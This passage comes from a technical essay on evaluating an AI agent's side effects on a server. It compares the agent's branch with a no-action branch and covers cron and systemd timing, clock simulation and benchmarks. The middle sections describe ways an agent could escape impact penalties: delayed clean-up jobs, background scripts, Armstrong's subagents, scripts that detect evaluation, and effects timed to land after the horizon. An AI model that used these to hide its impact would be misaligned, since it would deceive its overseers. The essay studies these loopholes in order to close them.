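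A more ambitious form of undo tries to rebuild the history without the mistake. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson built an email store that logs its users' actions. After an operator repairs a fault, the system replays those actions on the repaired version and compensates for differences users may notice. An evaluator could similarly restore the shop to 14:00 and replay the customers' orders without the agent's actions. With mocks in place of the payment and mail companies, this would produce a no-action branch after the event without sending duplicate receipts.

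But the log records what customers did while the agent was working in the shop. If the agent halves the price of a kettle at 14:03 and a café owner orders ten at 14:06, the replay has her ordering ten at full price. If the agent had done nothing, she might have bought one or none.

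## Scheduled jobs and delayed effects

Many programs on a server run on a schedule, so an agent's side effects can appear long after the agent has stopped. On the shop's server, the backup fails twelve hours after the owner's request. To find effects like this, the evaluator has to know which jobs the agent may have affected and keep both branches running on matching clocks until those jobs have finished.

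### The disk-space task hour by hour

Suppose the owner makes her request on a Tuesday. The agent deletes the archives and adds the weekly clean-up job, which deletes archives more than 30 days old every Sunday at 03:00. It also leaves a small script running in the background that checks the disk once a minute and deletes the oldest logs whenever less than 45 GB is free. Both branches are isolated copies with the same orders and the same stand-ins for outside services.

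| Time | Agent's branch | No-action branch |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | Fork | Fork |
| 14:02 | The agent deletes the archives | |
| 14:03 | The agent adds the clean-up job | |
| 14:04 | The agent starts the disk script | |
| 14:05 | The agent reports success and stops | |
| 14:10 | Logs rotate | Logs rotate |
| 23:40 | The disk script deletes the oldest logs | |
| Wednesday 02:00 | The backup starts and fails | The backup starts and succeeds |
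| Sunday 03:00 | The clean-up job deletes an archive that has just turned 30 days old | |

The logs rotate in both branches, so the rotation isn't an effect of the agent. It would look like an effect if the evaluator compared the agent's branch at 14:12 with a no-action branch whose clock still read 14:05, because the job would have run only in the agent's branch. Comparing the branches at the same clock time avoids this error.

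The backup also starts in both branches, but the files it copies differ. The agent never touched the backup's schedule, so the difference shows only in the backup's output. The evaluator has to let the backup finish in both branches and compare the outputs.

The clean-up job exists only in the agent's branch. It appears in a list of scheduled jobs as soon as the agent creates it, more than four days before the job deletes anything.

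The disk script appears in no such list because it is an ordinary running process. It has no next run time, since it acts whenever the disk fills up. Whether it is still running at 23:40 depends on the harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that tracks the background tasks its agent has started. To stop a task, the harness signals the whole process group, which includes any programs the task has started, and after five seconds it kills whatever is still running. If the owner's harness stops background tasks this way at the end of every job, the evaluator should let it do so in the test. If it doesn't, killing the script by hand would remove a real side effect.

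An agent can also schedule its own later work. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that creates its own reminders, recurring tasks and work sessions, with a default limit of 20 autonomous cycles an hour. If such an agent stops at 14:05 with a session booked for 20:00, that session is a result of the task, so the evaluator should let it run when measuring the whole task. In a stepwise branch, where the agent is supposed to stop for good, the harness has to block the session.

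### Why equal numbers of steps mislead

In a gridworld, an action and a no-op each take one time step, so two branches with the same number of steps have run for the same amount of time. But a language-model agent's steps take much longer than an idle copy's. *LongBusBench* (2026), a test of agents that control bus routes, measured median delays of 48 to 55 seconds per decision. About one decision in ten took longer than two and a half minutes.

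An agent's 50 actions on the shop's server take about 42 minutes at 50 seconds each, while an idle branch that runs `true` 50 times finishes in under a second. If the evaluator compares the branches after 50 steps each, the agent's branch is at 14:42 and the idle branch is still at 14:00. A log rotation and 42 minutes of orders then appear to be the agent's doing.

The opposite error occurs if the harness pauses the agent's branch during each call to the model, as turn-based benchmarks do, while the idle branch keeps running. The idle branch then collects orders that the agent's branch never had time to receive. *LongBusBench* ran the same agents with the simulator paused during model calls and with its clock running. With the best agent, waits were 424.9 seconds when the simulator paused and 437.9 when it kept running, a difference that could be due to chance, and the ranking of the five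 controllers didn't change. Pausing therefore did little harm when all the agents being compared had the same pauses, but in a no-action comparison, pausing only one branch directly causes false differences.

The simplest solution is to run both branches without pausing and compare them when both clocks read $T$, the end time in the procedure for $N$ actions. If one branch has to pause, the other should pause at the same clock time and for the same duration.

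### What a paused copy does about missed jobs

Some pauses are hard to avoid. An evaluator may keep a snapshot overnight before running it, and Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox uses a signal to stop its template processes while the rest of the machine keeps running. When such a copy resumes, its clock may have passed the scheduled times of several jobs. The scheduler determines what happens to those jobs.

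The traditional Linux scheduler, cron, checks which jobs are due in the current minute. According to its manual page, *cron(8)*, if local time jumps forward by less than three hours, cron immediately runs the jobs it would have run in the skipped interval, but only those that run at a specific time or less often than hourly. It treats a change of more than three hours as a correction and uses the new time. A cron process in a copy frozen for two hours should also run its missed jobs, because it finds the same jump when it resumes, although the manual describes only changes to the clock.

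If a copy freezes from 01:30 to 03:30, the 02:00 backup should start at 03:30, but the hourly log rotations at 02:10 and 03:10 are probably lost. If it freezes from 22:00 to 03:30, cron should skip the backup. An evaluator who froze only the no-action branch for that longer period would conclude that the agent had caused the backup to run.

Many Linux systems use systemd timers instead. According to *systemd.timer(5)*, when a machine wakes from sleep, systemd catches up on all the calendar timers that came due in the meantime. It starts each timer's job only once, even if the timer came due several times. After a night asleep, the shop's server would therefore run one log rotation rather than a dozen, at the same time as the backup. The two jobs normally run at different times, so the backup might now copy a log file while the rotation is replacing it.

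A copy that boots from its disk has missed jobs for a different reason: no scheduler was running. By default, systemd doesn't run these jobs later. If the timer has `Persistent=true`, systemd keeps the time of the last run on disk and starts a missed job as soon as the timer is active again. Another scheduler, anacron, counts in days and, according to *anacron(8)*, doesn't assume that the machine runs continuously. The Debian Handbook notes that anacron often starts overdue jobs a few minutes after the machine boots. A copy that boots at 09:00 may therefore run its nightly backup at 09:05, or not at all.

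Other systemd settings can separate two branches even if neither pauses:

- A timer with a random delay normally draws a new one before each run, so the backup may start at 02:04 in one branch and 02:17 in the other.
- A timer can keep its delay fixed, but systemd derives the fixed value partly from the machine's ID. If the evaluator gives each copy a new ID, the delays differ again.
- Timers that count from the last boot start over if the copy boots afresh. If such a timer's moment has already passed when systemd activates it, the job starts immediately.
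- A timer can start a job whenever the system clock jumps, so correcting the clock in one branch may run a job there.

A virtual machine restored from a snapshot may start with its clock still set to the time of the snapshot. Before resuming the two branches, the evaluator should check their clocks, and afterwards compare the logs of which jobs ran and when. If a job ran at different times in the two branches, the evaluator should find out why before attributing its effects to the agent.

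### Jobs that later forks already contain

Forking before every action can miss the effects of jobs and processes that the agent leaves behind. Once the agent has added the clean-up job, every later copy contains it, so the job runs in both branches of every later comparison and its effects cancel. Only the comparison for the action that created the job can reveal these effects, and only if that comparison runs past Sunday at 03:00. If it ends at 14:15, the job counts as one changed schedule file.

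This matters most for an agent that works on a server for weeks. Suppose someone trains it with a stepwise penalty and fifteen-minute rollouts. On Sunday the archive disappears in the agent's branch, but it also disappears in the copy forked just before the agent's latest action, so the penalty is zero. The same happens on every later Sunday, whereas an inaction baseline would count every deletion.

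Armstrong developed a more general version of this problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In his example, a robot in a gridworld earns its reward by reaching a blue button. It is subject to an attainable utility penalty with a stepwise baseline and a single auxiliary goal $R$, which is to reach a red button. The penalty is zero in any step in which the robot does nothing.

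The robot can use this by building a second robot, a subagent, from nearby parts. Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing for the rest of the episode and incurs no penalty, whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur one, and Armstrong showed how to avoid that too. The first robot programs the subagent to stay still for its first two turns and then act freely. When the subagent is activated, the first robot could still reach the red button in the same number of moves as before, so it incurs no penalty.

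The clean-up job is a very simple subagent. It does nothing until Sunday, and if the comparison ends before then, the agent receives no penalty for it.

Longer rollouts help, but in Armstrong's analysis the result depends on what they assume the first robot does. If they assume that it follows some policy $\pi_0$, such as walking to the red button, the robot can program the subagent to stay out of the way as long as the first robot follows $\pi_0$, and to act without restriction otherwise. The subagent then looks harmless in the rollouts, but the first robot actually stands still, so the subagent is unrestricted.

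The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out a flaw in the first version of this argument, and Armstrong corrected it. The trick fails if the rollouts assume that the first robot does nothing, because the first robot also does nothing in reality, so the subagent can't tell a rollout from reality. From the moment the subagent exists, such a rollout amounts to an inaction baseline.

Something similar could happen when an evaluator measures attainable utility on a forked server. If a script deletes files only when no agent has a session open, the agents would find their goals as achievable as ever. The evaluator can prevent this by leaving both branches idle until $T$ before starting the agents, provided that the script acts before $T$. A longer horizon wouldn't help if the script instead checks whether the real payment company answers and does no harm when it finds a stand-in.

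Even with an inaction baseline, the robot can use a subagent to avoid part of the penalty, which measures only what the robot itself could do. In one of Armstrong's worlds, the short path to the blue button passes the red one. The robot would be penalized for walking there because it would gain the ability to press the red button quickly, but it can send a subagent without penalty. This works only if the robot gives up some control over the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the robot could in effect press the red button itself, and the penalty would rise.

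Subagents are less useful for hiding a loss of ability. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for that. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine attainable utility, which is meant to stop an agent from gaining power, much more than they undermine relative reachability, which counts only losses.

One possible fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but Armstrong doubted that anyone could define them. A subagent might have no choices to make. A boulder rolling past the red button would achieve the same thing, but it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn.

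Another commenter questioned whether a subagent could know that the first robot was pursuing $R$, since the best way to pursue $R$ depends on what the subagent does. Armstrong replied that the subagent doesn't need to know this and only has to get out of the way when the first robot starts moving. It can do this with a simple rule, like the script that watches for open sessions.

The commenters also disagreed about what the argument implies for impact measures. One thought that a robust measure would need specific facts about its environment, much as people consider a child's age before deciding whether the parents are responsible for a vase the child broke. Turner replied that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction.

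Counting changed files avoids the part of the problem that comes from measuring abilities. If the clean-up job deletes an archive before $T$, the archive is missing from the agent's branch, just as if the agent had deleted it directly. The remaining loophole is that a job can always run after the comparison ends.

### Choosing a horizon

The evaluator can base the end time on the jobs waiting to run. When the agent has finished, the evaluator lists these jobs in both branches. On the shop's server, this means checking cron's files (`/etc/crontab`, `/etc/cron.d` and `/var/spool/cron`), anacron's file, the systemd timers and any schedule the harness keeps. Claude Code, for example, has its own scheduler.

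Write $f_j$ for the next time job $j$ is due, $\delta_j$ for its largest possible delay and $\ell_j$ for how long it takes. The comparison should then run at least until

$$T = \max_j\,(f_j + \delta_j + \ell_j)$$

A backup due at 02:00, with a random delay of up to 15 minutes and a running time of 25 minutes, may finish as late as 02:40, so the horizon $T$ must extend to then. Including the clean-up job moves $T$ to shortly after 03:00 on Sunday, about 109 hours after the fork, and takes roughly nine times as many sandbox-hours as waiting only for the backup.

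Jobs can create other jobs, so the evaluator should list the pending jobs again at $T$ and extend the horizon if there are new ones. These extensions may never end, and waiting for a yearly job would be impractical, so the horizon needs an upper limit.

The two branches' job lists are also worth comparing as part of the environment state. A job that is present in only one branch, or has a different time or command, counts as a difference even before it runs. This comparison finds the 14:05 clean-up job and would also show that an agent had switched off log rotation. The evaluator should compare running processes in the same way, which finds the disk script.

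A schedule entry doesn't show what the job will do or whether it will work. *Words to World* (2026) reports that agents using Codex and Claude Code in SimuHome, a simulated home, often scheduled actions that failed to bring a device into the required state by the next check. Instead of waiting until Sunday, the evaluator can copy the agent's branch again and run the clean-up command there immediately to see what it would delete today. It might delete nothing because the next archive won't be 30 days old until later in the week. In that case, reading the command or adding an old test file would be more informative.

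The disk script has no next run time to add to the formula, but the evaluator can trigger it by filling the disk of a spare copy until less than 45 GB is free.

An agent trained on these comparisons could learn to schedule effects just after a fixed horizon. In the discussion of her 2020 post, Vika suggested choosing the number of steps at random and running both the agent's policy and inaction for that long. She proposed this to make the penalty independent of the time since the start, but a random length would also make it harder for the agent to time effects to fall after the comparison ends.

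### Moving the clock forward

A simulated clock lets the evaluator skip most of the waiting. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple that tests agents over several simulated weeks. Its clock runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy, and otherwise jumps to the next scheduled event. A test covering 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 real hours. In one run, the clock jumped 15.6 hours in one second to reach a nightly job at 02:00.

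Busy programs need to run at normal speed, because speeding up a simulated clock doesn't make a backup job copy files any faster. If the clock ran at ten times normal speed throughout, a 25-minute backup would appear to take more than four hours and might time out or overlap with other jobs.

The shop has no long idle periods, since customers order all evening. An evaluator who forwards live orders can't move the clock ahead, because customers haven't placed tonight's orders yet. Replaying last Tuesday's orders in both branches would work, with the scheduler treating each order as an event.

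Clock jumps can also cause missed jobs. If the evaluator moves the clock from 14:15 straight to 02:15, cron skips the 02:00 backup because the change is more than three hours. The backup runs if the evaluator moves the clock to 01:59 instead and lets it run through 02:00. The eleven log rotations in between are still skipped unless the evaluator also stops the jump just before each one and lets the clock run through it.

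The several ways to change the time that programs see affect different clocks. Linux has a real-time clock for the date and time of day, and other clocks that measure intervals and only count forward. *time_namespaces(7)* describes a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own offset for the interval clocks, so that they stay consistent when a container moves to another machine or restarts from a checkpoint. The feature doesn't cover the real-time clock, so it can't bring the 02:00 backup forward. It also can't make the interval clocks jump during a run, because the offset is fixed once the first process has joined the group.

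SCLATE uses libfaketime, a library that intercepts a program's requests for the time. According to Debian's *FAKETIME(1)*, it can shift the clock, freeze it or change its speed, and it also adjusts file timestamps. A change list distributed by Debian also includes support for interval clocks, sleeping and alarms. In Jung and colleagues' tests, the simulated date appeared in the shell, in the harnesses' instructions to the model and in the records in the agents' memory systems.

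The library doesn't work with statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of library code, or with programs that run with the administrator's rights regardless of who starts them. These programs still get the real time. This matters on a server, where a database that gets the real time may date tonight's orders to this afternoon.

Changing the clock's speed is also unreliable for child processes, because each one restarts the time calculation. Suppose the clock runs at ten times normal speed from 14:00. After one real hour, the parent program sees midnight, but a child it starts then may see 15:00. Schedulers start every job as a child process, so the backup would have this problem. According to libfaketime's *Releases*, several processes can share one virtual time. This should avoid the problem if the evaluator sets up sharing for all of them.

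If each branch has its own virtual machine, the evaluator can set the real-time clock inside the machine instead. Every program in it, including statically linked ones, then reads the same time. Containers on one host can't be set to different times this way because they share the kernel's real-time clock.

Anything outside the copy stays at the real time. *Changing what time a process thinks it is with libfaketime* mentions certificates, which prove a website's identity and expire on a set date. A copy whose clock is three months ahead may reject the mail provider's certificate. A one-hour login token expires once the clock jumps past that hour, and an outside service may refuse a request dated next Sunday. These failures affect both branches, so they don't look like effects of the agent, but they can hide real ones, just as cutting the network hid the failed backup. Stand-ins for outside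 services therefore need the same simulated clock as the server, and certificates and tokens that are valid on the simulated date.

### Test environments with their own events

Some recent test environments for agents simulate time, which makes a no-action branch much easier to create. Meta's *ARE* (2025) is a platform for simulated apps such as email and a calendar. Events on it can occur at a set time or a set delay after another event, whether or not the agent acts. Meta's benchmark on this platform, *Gaia2* (2026), also counts the time the model takes to respond, so a friend's message may arrive while the agent is still deciding what to do.

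An ARE environment runs identically each time if it has the same starting state and random seed. An evaluator could therefore run a scenario once with the agent and once without, which would give a no-action branch without copying any processes. When an agent uses the wait tool, the simulation jumps from event to event, so waiting is fast. Events that depend on the agent, such as a reply to its email, rightly do not occur in the no-action branch.

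Gaia2's phone environment pauses between turns while it waits for the user. If the idle agent ends its turn, the clock stops and the scheduled messages never arrive. The null action therefore has to be a wait that lasts as long as the other agent's run.

Jung and colleagues ran 50 Gaia2 scenarios in SCLATE and on Meta's own system. In both, every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of the intended time. Results for the same scenario differed between the systems about as often as between two runs on the same system. This suggests that background events can be timed accurately enough for comparing branches, and that variation in the agent's own behavior is the larger concern.

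Other environments can represent only some of the events on the shop's server. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates a working day in an organisation, only the agent's calls advance the clock. Each turn adds 30 simulated seconds for thinking, and most of the day passes when the agent chooses to wait. If an agent made no calls, the clock would never advance. The benchmark also can't represent a process that runs alongside the agent, so it couldn't include the disk script.

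*ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents over days or weeks of replayed events. The agent looks things up and submits results as the replay runs, but nothing it does changes the events. The replay therefore already shows what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and the agent has no side effects there to measure.
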